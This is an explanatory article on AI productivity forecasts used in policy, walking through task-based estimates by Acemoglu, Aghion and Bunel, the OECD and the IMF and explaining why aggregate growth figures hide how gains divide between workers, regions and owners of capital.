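# AI productivity forecasts in policy: what the averages leave out about workers, regions and incomes

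## What a productivity forecast measures and what an average hides

An AI productivity forecast estimates how much artificial intelligence will add to what an economy produces. Economists usually publish it as one number for a country or the world, such as the percentage points added to yearly growth or the percentage added to output by a future date. This is an *aggregate forecast*, a projection of one economy-wide total. Governments quote these forecasts in AI strategies and build some of them into budgets. AI's *distributional effect* is how the change in income divides between people, between places, or between workers and the owners of capital. Nobody can work out this effect from the aggregate forecast.

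### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a given period, counted once. *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, describes GDP as the sum of value added across all industries. An industry's value added is the value of the goods and services it ships minus the value of the energy, materials and services it used to make them. GDP is also a sum of incomes, because each dollar of value added goes to someone as pay, profit, rent or tax.

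Productivity compares output with what went into producing it. *Labour productivity* is output per hour worked, or per worker. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital taken together. A firm that buys its staff better machines will raise its output per hour even if it uses the machines no more cleverly than its neighbours do, and that gain counts towards labour productivity and not towards TFP. The bureau connects the two measures with an approximation:

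*growth of labour productivity ≈ growth of TFP + (capital's weight × growth of capital per hour worked) + (labour's weight × growth of labour composition)*

The weights are the shares of capital and labour in total cost, and labour composition adjusts for changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in US private nonfarm business grew by 2.2 per cent in 2025. TFP contributed 0.8 percentage points, additional capital 0.9 and labour composition 0.4, with the missing tenth due to rounding. A forecast that AI will add half a point to "productivity" may therefore refer to either labour productivity or TFP. Turning a TFP forecast into a GDP forecast also requires assumptions about investment and hours worked.

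TFP is a residual, the growth that remains once statisticians have accounted for the inputs they can measure. Better technology raises it, but so do better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources from one use to another. The accounting framework goes back to the economist Robert Solow, who wrote output as *Q = A × f(K, L)*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the state of technology. Since *A* stands outside the function, an improvement in technology multiplies output without favouring either input. The framework also assumes competitive markets, in which firms pay each input the value of what its last unit adds. Under these assumptions, if *K* and *L* are fixed, a one per cent rise in *A* raises wages and the return on capital by one per cent each. This equal division is built into the assumptions, so treating it as a finding is circular. The assumption does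 little harm in a record of the past, because the bureau recalculates the cost shares from each year's data, but a forecaster has no such data for 2035.

### Points of growth and per cent of output

Forecasts also differ in whether they concern the growth rate or the level of output, and people who quote them often confuse the two. Suppose an economy produces 100 and grows by 1.5 per cent a year, reaching 116.1 after ten years. If AI adds one *percentage point* to growth in each of those years, the economy reaches 128.0, which is 10.3 per cent more than without AI. If AI instead raises the *level* of output by one per cent, once, the economy reaches 117.2. A careless reader could call either "a one per cent gain", but after ten years the first gain is about ten times the second.

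If growth drops back to 1.5 per cent after the ten years, output stays 10.3 per cent above its old path, but if the extra percentage point lasts, the gap keeps widening. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats effects on productivity levels and on growth rates as separate possibilities. *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) describes a pessimistic future and an optimistic one in which the growth rate is permanently higher.

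### Measures of who receives the income

The *mean* income is total income divided by the number of people or households. The *median* is the middle income, with half above it and half below. The Census Bureau reports in *Income in the United States* that the median American household income in 2024 was $83,730 before tax. A few very large incomes raise the mean without changing the median.

The *Gini coefficient* summarizes the income distribution in one number, from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has all the income. Economists often multiply it by 100 and express it in Gini points.

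The *labour share* is the part of income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest goes to owners of capital. The labour share falls whenever hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour (with both in the same prices), so it can decline even while wages and productivity rise. Its size depends on the definition. For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a labour share of 53.0 per cent of output, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. For the same quarter, Main Street Independent reported 49.6 per cent, based on Commerce Department data, in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The bureau divides by the output of the business sector, which leaves out general government, while the Commerce Department divides by the gross domestic income of the whole country.

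### Whose growth the average counts

An economy of five people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 has a total income of 200, a mean of 40 and a median of 30. The table shows three ways the total could grow by 10 per cent.

| | At the start | Only the richest gains, by 20% | Everyone gains 10% | Only the poorest gains, by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 200 | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Growth of the total | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
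| Average of the five growth rates | – | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Mean income | 40 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Median income | 30 | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| Gini points | 40.0 | 43.6 | 40.0 | 30.9 |

When only the richest of the five people gains, the other four have what they had before. The five growth rates average 4 per cent (20 per cent for one person and zero for four), and the median does not change. Income per head still grows by 10 per cent, just as it does when everyone gains. The last column shows that income per head can also grow more slowly than the average of the individual rates, because the poorest person's income has to triple to raise total income as much as a 20 per cent rise for the richest does.

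The reason is that the growth of a total is a weighted average of individual growth rates, in which each person's weight is that person's share of income at the start:

*growth of total income = Σ (person's share of income × person's growth rate)*

The richest person has half of all income, so a 20 per cent gain for that person adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 per cent to total income. The poorest has a twentieth, so the same percentage gain would add one per cent. GDP growth works the same way if GDP is treated as the sum of everybody's income. Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020), in *The Two Growth Rates of the Economy*, follow the usual terminology in calling this a "plutocratic" measure of growth, as opposed to a "democratic" one that gives every person's growth rate equal weight. They trace the distinction to work by Hollis Chenery and colleagues in 1974.

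Adamou and colleagues compute the democratic rate from logarithms of income, which makes it the growth rate of the geometric mean. In the example with the richest person's raise, it is 3.7 per cent instead of 4. A statistician needs only the distribution of incomes at the start and at the end to compute it, and need not follow the same people from one year to the next. The measure therefore cannot distinguish an economy in which the poor stay poor from one in which people change places in the income distribution.

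Adamou and colleagues also show that the two rates differ even when nobody has an advantage. In their model, each person's income is multiplied at every step by a random factor, with the same odds for everyone. With average growth of 5 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, the typical person's income grows in the long run by only 3 per cent a year, because a few lucky people pull the mean up. They offer this as a null model, a baseline in which only luck makes one person's income grow faster than another's. The effect of a technology that favoured some occupations over others would be added to this baseline.

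The amount an average hides varies a good deal. In April 2026 the French statistical office, INSEE, reported that real disposable income in France, adjusted for household size, rose by 0.3 per cent on average in 2023, or about 90 euros. It fell by 4.6 per cent (720 euros) for the poorest fifth of people and rose by 2.2 per cent (1,410 euros) for the richest fifth. INSEE cautions that its method may slightly understate earnings growth at the bottom, because it assumes that some kinds of income grew uniformly while the minimum wage was rising fast. Even so, a small correction would hardly close a gap of nearly seven percentage points. The difference was smaller in the United States in 2025, when real income grew by 1.5 per cent for the lowest fifth of households and by 2.1 per cent overall, according to official figures cited by Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation.

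British figures show the opposite. *Measuring National Income Growth Democratically* (2022), a paper from the UK's Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), allocates all national income to a sample of households and compares the two kinds of average for 2006 to 2017. Inequality fell over those years, and the democratic measure grew by 0.1 per cent more than the plutocratic one. An average therefore does not always make the economy look better than it is, and sometimes it hides very little, but one has to look at the distribution to find out.

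Adamou and colleagues still regard GDP growth as an accurate measure of productive capacity, which governments have good reason to track. *Measuring growth democratically*, an opinion article in The Financial Express, argues that weighting by income shares is appropriate for macroeconomic analysis but causes problems when people use GDP as a proxy for progress. In a blog post, the French statistical office INSEE (2023) wrote that a first major limitation of GDP is that aggregate growth does not show how that growth is distributed. National accounts do show how value added is divided between firms and employees, as INSEE pointed out, but in their standard form they treat households as a single block. INSEE has since drawn on ESCoE's research for an experimental "balanced growth indicator". The indicator, planned for 2025 according to ESCoE's *Developing democratic measures of income growth*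 (2025), gives equal weight to the income growth of each household category. Whether a government should go further and give more weight to a pound gained by a poorer person is an ethical question that the choice of statistic cannot settle.

### The divisions that matter for AI

Four divisions matter most with AI, and one is between workers. Economists describe a job's *exposure* to AI as the share of its tasks that AI could perform or assist. Whether the worker gains also depends on *complementarity*, the degree to which AI makes the worker more valuable instead of replacing them, on *displacement*, the transfer of tasks from workers to AI, and on bargaining. Brynjolfsson and Unger describe a future in which AI helps the least experienced workers most, and inequality falls if employers share the gains.

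Income is also divided between labour and capital. If AI takes over paid tasks that people used to do, the income from those tasks may go to the owners of the software, the computers or the firm. The labour share would reflect this shift, but a Gini coefficient based on a survey of earnings would reflect only part of it, because such a survey leaves out profits.

A national average combines regions whose residents do different kinds of work. A region's output can also differ from its residents' income. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates productivity for individual US states, it assigns much of the output to the state where the establishment is located, but the owners may live elsewhere.

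A forecast for the whole world does not show how the gains are divided between countries. World output could grow by the same amount whether every country gained or only a few rich ones did. A separate forecast for each country would show which ones produce more, but not how much of the gain their residents keep. GDP includes the profits that foreign owners earn on production inside the border, so part of the income from an AI gain in a country's GDP can go abroad.

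### Two ways to lose the division

A government document that gives only a total may do so for either of two reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The first is *omission in the model*. The forecaster may have estimated which tasks AI can do and how much it cuts their cost, then simply added up the savings. This calculation includes no households, no regions and perhaps no owners of capital, so it cannot show how the gains are distributed among them. A minister who wanted to know that would have to commission different research.

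The other is *omission in the citation*, where the researchers examined who gains but the person quoting them reported only the total. The OECD paper by Filippucci and colleagues could easily be cited this way. Its main findings include the possibility that AI will revive sluggish productivity growth and, directly afterwards, the possibility that it will widen distributional divides. An official who copied only the first would leave out how the gains are divided, and could easily fix this by adding the second. Brynjolfsson and Unger also discuss productivity and inequality separately, with a better and a worse future for each, so a reader who takes away only the productivity half has chosen to leave out inequality.

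In a mixed case, a model may separate workers from owners of capital but treat all workers as one person, and a citation may then drop even that split. The complaint that "averages mislead" does not distinguish these cases, and it is unfair to researchers who reported a distribution that others ignored. Testing it requires checking both what the forecasting models compute and how much of that the writers of strategies and budgets kept.

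## How task-level savings become one growth figure

Most published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity start from single tasks, such as drafting a letter or answering a customer's complaint. The forecaster estimates how much cheaper AI makes these tasks and what share of the economy they make up, then multiplies the two. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting". Its best-known user, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, estimates in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

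### Hulten's theorem and its conditions

The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly more productive, total output grows by that improvement times the activity's weight, which is the spending on the activity divided by GDP:

*growth of total output ≈ Σ (spending on an activity ÷ GDP) × growth of that activity's productivity*

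*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives a simple example in which a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, and total output falls by 2 per cent. If instead the same goods take 10 per cent fewer inputs to make, people and machines worth about 2 per cent of GDP become free for other uses. In a competitive economy they add about as much in their next use as they cost in the last one, so the forecaster does not need to know where they go. This makes the theorem convenient, but it also leaves individual people out of the calculation.

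The theorem holds only if prices reflect costs, wages reflect what workers add to output, and the total amount of labour and capital stays the same and stays in use. Its result describes the economy after it has fully adjusted, which may take years.

The change also has to be small, because a large one alters the weights. If AI makes legal documents much cheaper and clients do not order proportionally more, law takes a smaller share of spending, and further savings in law add less to overall growth. Economists call this kind of drag a Baumol effect. It hardly matters for a gain as small as Acemoglu's. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, compares the simple product with a full simulation for scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues. In the mildest scenario, the simple product gives 0.72 per cent and the simulation 0.7 per cent. In the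 most extreme, they give 14.4 and 13.4 per cent.

Acemoglu also assumes that AI's effects come from making tasks cheaper or more productive, so the sum would not include a scientific discovery that AI made possible.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu's upper estimate is the product of four inputs:

*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066*

The 0.20 is the share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI, weighted by each task's share of GDP. It comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, by whether a language model could substantially shorten them. They based the ratings on the models of 2023, so tasks that only later models can do count as unexposed. The figure also does not show how the exposed tasks are distributed among workers. If all workers earned the same, 20 per cent could mean that AI can do a fifth of everyone's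 job, or that it can do the whole job of one worker in five and nothing for the rest.

The 0.23 is the share of exposed tasks for which AI is worth its cost. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that US firms would save money by using computer vision, software that interprets images, in only 23 per cent of the relevant tasks. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a paralegal on $40 an hour whose AI tool saves five minutes on a drafting task. Those minutes are worth $3.33, and setting up the tool and checking its work can easily cost that much. At $400 an hour, they would be worth $33. The profitable tasks are therefore probably more common among well-paid workers and in large firms, which can spread the set-up cost, but the 23 per cent average does not show this.

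Together, the first two inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6 per cent of the economy within ten years. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu acknowledged that AI models might eventually do much more than that, but he did not expect them to.

The 0.27 is the average saving in labour cost on an affected task. Acemoglu averaged the gains from two experiments, 40 per cent in professional writing and 14 per cent in customer service. Gains differ between workers as well as tasks. *Ignore the doomsayers*, a newspaper article by Aghion, Bunel and a colleague, mentions a study of knowledge workers in which the less productive ones gained most at first. An average saving also doesn't show whether the firm uses the time to serve more customers or to employ fewer people.

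The 0.535 is labour's share of the cost, adjusted for exposure to AI. In this calculation AI saves only labour, and the cost of offices and computers stays the same. A 27 per cent saving on labour is therefore a 14.4 per cent saving on the whole task, and 14.4 per cent of 4.6 per cent is 0.66 per cent. The labour share is the only one of the four inputs that separates workers from owners of capital. The forecaster supplies it, and it describes the division before AI has any effect, though a reader could easily mistake it for a distributional result. The formula does not give the labour share afterwards.

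Acemoglu then argues that even 0.66 per cent may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. He expects smaller savings on those tasks and lowers the total to less than 0.53 per cent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives his June 2026 estimate as roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade, little changed from the earlier figure.

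### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel's central estimate has the same four parts:

*0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068*

That is 6.8 per cent over ten years. The last column of the table starts from Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent and replaces his inputs with theirs, one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
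| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

Exposure makes the largest difference. Aghion and Bunel take their 60 per cent from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who rated the abilities that jobs require rather than the tasks. Aghion and Bunel treat this share of tasks as a share of GDP, assuming that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. That assumption is doubtful, because *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts exposure at 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in finance, telecoms and similar services and at about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction.

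Aghion and Bunel's case is stronger on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 per cent reflects the cost of computer vision at the time of the study, so keeping it for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by about 22 per cent a year, as they had been, firms could profitably automate about half of the exposed vision tasks within a decade. If costs fall by 50 per cent a year, the share would reach about 80 per cent. These estimates may not apply to language models, and Aghion and Bunel suspect that the share would rise faster for generative AI.

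For the saving per task, they add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent. They say Acemoglu left it out because the task was too narrowly defined. For customer service staff, they use the gain of about 25 per cent reached after some months, not the 14 per cent of the first month. Their average is 40 per cent, and they treat this productivity gain as an equal cut in labour cost. That is correct if workers need 40 per cent less time for a task. But if they get 40 per cent more done in an hour, labour cost per task falls by only 29 per cent, and the ten-year total would be about 5 per cent instead of 6.8.

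The labour share of 0.57 comes from Acemoglu's draft and was used for lack of better evidence. The draft's headline figure was 0.71 per cent, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu used a lower labour share in the published version.

Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 percentage points a year with the lowest plausible value for every input, and 1.24 with the highest. They also make a historical comparison that doesn't use tasks. Labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 per cent a year in Europe as electricity spread, and from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent in the United States with digital technology. If AI matches electricity, growth will rise by 1.3 points until adoption is complete, or by 0.8 if it matches digital technology. This comparison attributes the whole increase to the technology, although other things also sped up growth in those years. Neither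 method gives results for groups of workers, income levels or regions.

Later researchers have adjusted the inputs, which changes the total gain but doesn't show how it would be divided. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) links each year of progress in AI models to an 8 per cent reduction in the time a task takes. Ten such years would cut the remaining time by 57 per cent, making the saving per task much larger than Acemoglu's. According to *AI Economics*, the AI company Anthropic omits the profitability step from its January 2026 estimate, reasoning that people who already use its model Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. Its estimate is 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failures and for bottlenecks elsewhere in the work.

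### Why a correct total leaves the division open

On Acemoglu's inputs, $100 of affected work includes $53.50 of labour cost, and AI saves $14.40. The firm could use this saving to raise its remaining employees' pay, keep it as profit or lower its prices. The AI supplier could also take much of it by raising its fee. The gain in total output is roughly the same in each case.

Forecasters make assumptions about this, but a reader who sees only the total will not know them. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) leave the production of AI out of their model, which they consider justified as long as competition among AI producers passes the gains on to users through low prices. Aghion and Bunel are less confident about competition. They point out that a few large firms dominate the supply of data and computing power, and worry that this will hold back growth. Such dominance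 would also direct more of the saving to the owners of those firms.

The total also depends on what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 a day and AI can do the same work for $73, all spent on electricity, computers and other real resources. The firm saves $27 a day. If the clerk moves to another job worth $100 a day, the economy also gains $27. If the clerk stays unemployed, the firm still saves $27, but the economy is $73 a day worse off, because it gets the same clerical work as before and uses up $73 of resources that could have made something else. Hulten's theorem assumes that the clerk finds the new job. Even if everyone finds new work, the total does not show whether the clerk now earns less and somebody else more.

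An equation from growth accounting makes clear how much the total settles. If the amounts of labour and capital are fixed and markets are competitive, then

*growth of TFP = labour share × growth of real wages + capital share × growth of the real return on capital*

Hulten's theorem gives the TFP gain on the left-hand side, but many combinations of changes in wages and the return on capital on the right would fit it. Solow's framework, in which both rise equally, is one case. With a labour share of 60 per cent, a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent could also mean unchanged wages and a 1.65 per cent rise in the return on capital. Wages could even fall by 1 per cent if the return on capital rose by 3.15 per cent. The wage figure is itself an average, so many combinations of changes in individual workers' wages would fit it too. To work out which combination will occur, economists also need to know which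 workers AI can replace and how demand responds to lower prices. To estimate family incomes, they also need data on who owns the capital, as in the IMF's model of households with different amounts of wealth.

In the same paper, Acemoglu estimates effects by demographic group and finds that AI is unlikely to increase inequality as much as earlier automation did, because its impact is more evenly spread. He finds no evidence that it will reduce inequality in labour income, and he predicts a wider gap between capital and labour income. He also shows in theory that AI can increase inequality even when it makes low-skilled workers more productive, if it creates no new tasks for them. For example, if AI lets each call centre employee handle a third more calls and customers do not call more often, the centre needs a quarter fewer employees, and those who leave compete for similar jobs elsewhere.

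These results appear in the paper's abstract, a few lines below the 0.66 per cent total, so an official who quotes only the total has left them out. They don't show how family incomes would change, since many households have both wages and savings. Acemoglu also raises a problem with the total, which is that some new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may do harm and still count towards GDP.

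### The OECD's estimates by sector

Economists at the OECD have adapted Acemoglu's method so that it keeps sectors and countries apart. For each sector of each country they calculate:

*productivity gain over ten years = saving per task × share of tasks exposed × increase in the share of firms using AI*

They set the saving at 30 per cent, the average of the three most precise experimental estimates. The share of tasks exposed to AI varies by sector. They count a firm as an adopter only if it uses AI in core business functions, which excludes occasional uses such as an employee drafting an email with a chatbot. They then project adoption from today's rates along the S-shaped curves of earlier technologies, with electricity as the slow case, computers and the internet as the medium case, and mobile phones as the fast case. By 2034, projected adoption is 30 to about 60 per cent in the United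 States, Canada, Britain and Germany, and 15 to 50 per cent in France, Italy and Japan. In a sector with half its tasks exposed, a rise in adoption of 40 percentage points would increase productivity by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 per cent.

Filippucci and colleagues leave the labour share out of this formula. They reason that someone who finishes a task sooner also frees the computer and the office space, so they count the whole saving as TFP. Acemoglu uses a labour share of 0.535, and omitting it is enough to nearly double the result. The assumption seems reasonable for a firm that can put its offices and equipment to other uses, but less so for one that must keep paying for a half-empty building.

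Their 2025 estimates for the G7 countries are for labour productivity. In these estimates, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the United States and Britain and 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy and Japan, depending on the scenario. Labour productivity in the G7 grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to an OECD passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026). The figures for TFP would be lower. In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD's 2024 study, the same gains came to 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity.

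*AI Meets Trade* (March 2026) extends the estimates to all OECD and G20 economies. It measures real income per head, which also counts a country's gains when AI makes its imports cheaper. In the central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. Faster adoption makes the gains about 50 per cent larger on average, and slower adoption makes them about 40 per cent smaller. The model holds the employed share of the population constant, so AI cannot cause lasting unemployment in any of its scenarios.

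These papers report larger gains for finance than for construction and unequal gains across countries, but they do not divide the gain between a bank's analysts, clerks and shareholders. Filippucci and colleagues called for prompt action on training, education and redistribution in their 2024 overview, but the later estimates give no figures for who would need it.

### The range of forecasts in 2025 and 2026

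In an early forecast from 2023, Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over ten years, and 7 per cent to world GDP, as Tom Cunningham records in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Haskel and Corrado cite forecasts ranging from Acemoglu's 0.12 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year to the 3.5 points forecast by Michael Chui and colleagues in 2023.

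Newer estimates still differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact*, Santaniello and Moroz (2026) report the consultancy Oxford Economics' forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 3.5 per cent over a decade and 4.5 per cent in the long run. They place this at the cautious end of published long-run estimates, which range from around 1 per cent to more than 12 per cent. Their baseline assumes that AI mainly helps workers and does not cause a lasting rise in unemployment. The model also produces wage and employment figures for each country, but Santaniello and Moroz do not break the results down by income group.

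Haskel has presented an estimate that starts from investment instead of tasks. The announcement of his talk, MS2Discovery's *AI as an innovation*, gives a central estimate of up to one percentage point of labour productivity growth a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, based on recent spending on software and other intangible assets. The estimate is not broken down beyond these two regions.

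*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* takes its growth forecasts from a survey of economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expects US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. The survey also covers distribution. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the experts, asked to assume extremely rapid progress in AI by 2030, predicted growth of 3.5 per cent a year by 2050, with only 55 per cent of adults in the labour force and the richest tenth holding 80 per cent of wealth. Only 5.2 per cent of the variance in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities, so the experts disagreed far more about how a given level of capability would affect the economy.

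Some leaders and researchers in the AI industry expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider this extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they are very optimistic about the technology itself. They accept that standard growth theory permits it, since capital that replaces labour removes the bottleneck that labour had been. But it requires five things at once:

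- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things that AI has automated.
- Somebody buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology itself advance explosively.

The second item is the shifting-weights problem in Hulten's theorem on a much larger scale. Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline and stress that it is not a forecast. Even that would be enormous, because an economy growing 4.7 per cent a year doubles in 15 years. They add that Anthropic's own scenarios reach double-digit growth only in the most extreme case. In those scenarios, the strongest growth brings the greatest disruption for white-collar workers, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*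 (2026). Moll and Imas give their 4 to 5 per cent as a total and do not split it by income.

| Estimate | What it measures | Size | Distribution reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI's effect on TFP | At most 0.07 points a year | Demographic groups; capital and labour |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 | AI's effect on labour productivity | 0.2 to 1.3 points a year | Countries and sectors |
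| Filippucci and colleagues, with trade | AI's effect on real income per head | 0.1 to 0.95 points a year | Countries and sectors |
| MS2Discovery | AI's effect on labour productivity | Up to 1 point a year (US), 0.3 (Europe) | The two regions only |
| Santaniello and Moroz | AI's effect on US productivity | 3.5% in ten years, about 0.34 points a year | Countries and employment, not income groups |
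| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | All US GDP growth | 2.5% a year | Labour force participation; wealth of the top tenth |
| Moll and Imas | All GDP growth, advanced economies | 4 to 5% a year | None |

The last two rows include growth that would have happened without AI. If that growth is about 2 per cent a year, the figure from Moll and Imas leaves 2 to 3 points for AI, still well above any OECD estimate. Filippucci and colleagues warn against adding their gains to an existing growth projection, because such projections usually assume some continued technological progress. A budget office that did so would count part of the gain twice.

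The third item on Moll and Imas's list, whether anybody will buy the additional output, depends partly on who receives the income. Santaniello and Moroz compare two scenarios with fast adoption and similar productivity gains. In the first, AI mostly helps workers, and the world economy grows by close to 3 per cent a year in the 2030s, against 2.4 per cent in the baseline. In the second, displaced workers struggle to find new jobs, households have less to spend, and growth is 2.8 per cent. The additional growth is about a third smaller in the second scenario, so a forecaster who ignores what happens to displaced workers may also get total growth wrong.

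## Models that separate workers from owners of capital

The IMF's household model divides the gains from AI between wages and income from capital. IMF staff adapted it from *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), a study of how earlier automation affected incomes in the United States.

### Why owners can keep part of the gain

In the textbook growth model, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed long-run return. If automation pushes the return above that level, people save more until the extra capital brings it back down. Owners therefore gain only temporarily, and in the long run the whole productivity gain goes to wages. With a labour share of 60 per cent, Acemoglu's TFP gain of 0.66 per cent would raise the average wage by 1.1 per cent.

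Moll and colleagues change the assumption about saving. In their model, a household has a small chance each year of losing its entire fortune and starting again with only its wages. This stands in for the many ways in which fortunes end, such as a death without heirs. Because wealth keeps draining away, people hold more capital only if the return stays higher, so automation raises the return permanently. In the simplest version of the model:

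*return on wealth − discount rate = p × σ × net capital share*

The discount rate is the return that just compensates people for waiting, *p* is the yearly chance of losing a fortune, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to growing consumption. The net capital share is capital's share of income after wear and tear. In their calibration, *p* is 4.5 per cent and *σ* is 2, so a ten-point rise in the net capital share raises the return by 0.9 percentage points. Households that already own a lot then get richer faster, and less of the productivity gain goes to wages.

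Moll and colleagues apply a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States between 1980 and 2014. In the model, TFP rises by only about 2 per cent. Real wages fall by 10 per cent at the 25th percentile and rise by 7 per cent at the 95th. Total incomes fall by 5 to 10 per cent in the lower half of the distribution and rise by 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent. When they put the same automation into the textbook model, incomes rise by a fairly uniform 10 to 18 per cent. The results differ because the two models make different assumptions about how people save.

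Moll and colleagues attribute the whole fall in the US labour share over those years to automation, though they acknowledge that other things, such as higher mark-ups, also contributed. Their figures show what automation would have done if it had been the only cause of the fall.

### How AI changes a wage in the IMF model

The IMF model sorts workers into groups by income, and each group does its own kind of work. Some of a group's tasks are done by people and the rest by capital, which includes AI. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, give the wage in each group as a product:

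*wage = share of tasks left to people × (group's weight in output ÷ number of workers in the group) × total output*

AI can change all three parts. Displacement reduces the share of tasks left to people. Complementarity makes the remaining work more valuable and so raises the group's weight. Higher productivity raises total output, which lifts every group's wage.

Suppose AI raises the share of a group's tasks done by capital from 35 to 45 per cent, while total output grows by 10 per cent. The group's wage is multiplied by (0.55 ÷ 0.65) × 1.10, or 0.93, so it falls by 7 per cent. If AI also raises the group's weight by 10 per cent, the wage rises by 2 per cent. But the weights of all groups add up to one, so the combined weight of the other groups must fall. The wage of a group whose tasks AI cannot do would normally rise by 10 per cent, in line with output. If that group's weight fell by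 10 per cent, its wage would fall by 1 per cent.

Households earn income from their wealth as well as from wages. Some hold only safe assets such as bonds, while others invest in firms. When AI increases the demand for capital, returns rise more on investments in firms than on safe assets.

### What British households earn and own

To see which groups AI would affect, Rockall and colleagues use the Wealth and Assets Survey, which records the jobs, incomes and possessions of British households. Their sample covers 28,588 employees between 2016 and March 2020. They rank occupations by how far AI can replicate the abilities they require, and count the highest-ranked occupations, which together make up 30 per cent of all hours worked, as exposed.

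About 60 per cent of workers at the 90th income percentile are in jobs exposed to AI, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th. Earlier automation had the opposite pattern. Nearly half of the lowest earners were in jobs with many routine tasks, but fewer than a fifth of the highest earners were. The 30 per cent cut-off is a convention that keeps the two technologies comparable, so the survey shows which workers are exposed to AI but not how many.

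High earners also score higher on an index of complementarity, which rates how much a job's circumstances reduce the chance that AI will replace the worker. The score rises with income up to about the 80th percentile and then levels off. High earners also own far more wealth and keep more of it in shares and other risky assets. They therefore stand to lose the most from displacement, but also to gain the most from complementarity and higher returns. The survey alone cannot show which effect is larger.

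### Equal output, opposite effects on pay

In the IMF staff note *Gen-AI*, Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024) ran the model for Britain under three sets of assumptions. In all three, AI lowers the labour share by 5.5 percentage points, as much as the share fell between 1980 and 2014, and raises interest rates by almost 0.4 points. The results compare the economy before AI with the economy after it has fully adjusted to AI.

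In the low-complementarity scenario, AI only slightly increases the demand for workers whose jobs it complements. Output rises by almost 10 per cent, mainly because firms use more capital. Displacement reduces pay at the top, so inequality in labour income falls. Top earners' total incomes still rise, because their capital earns more.

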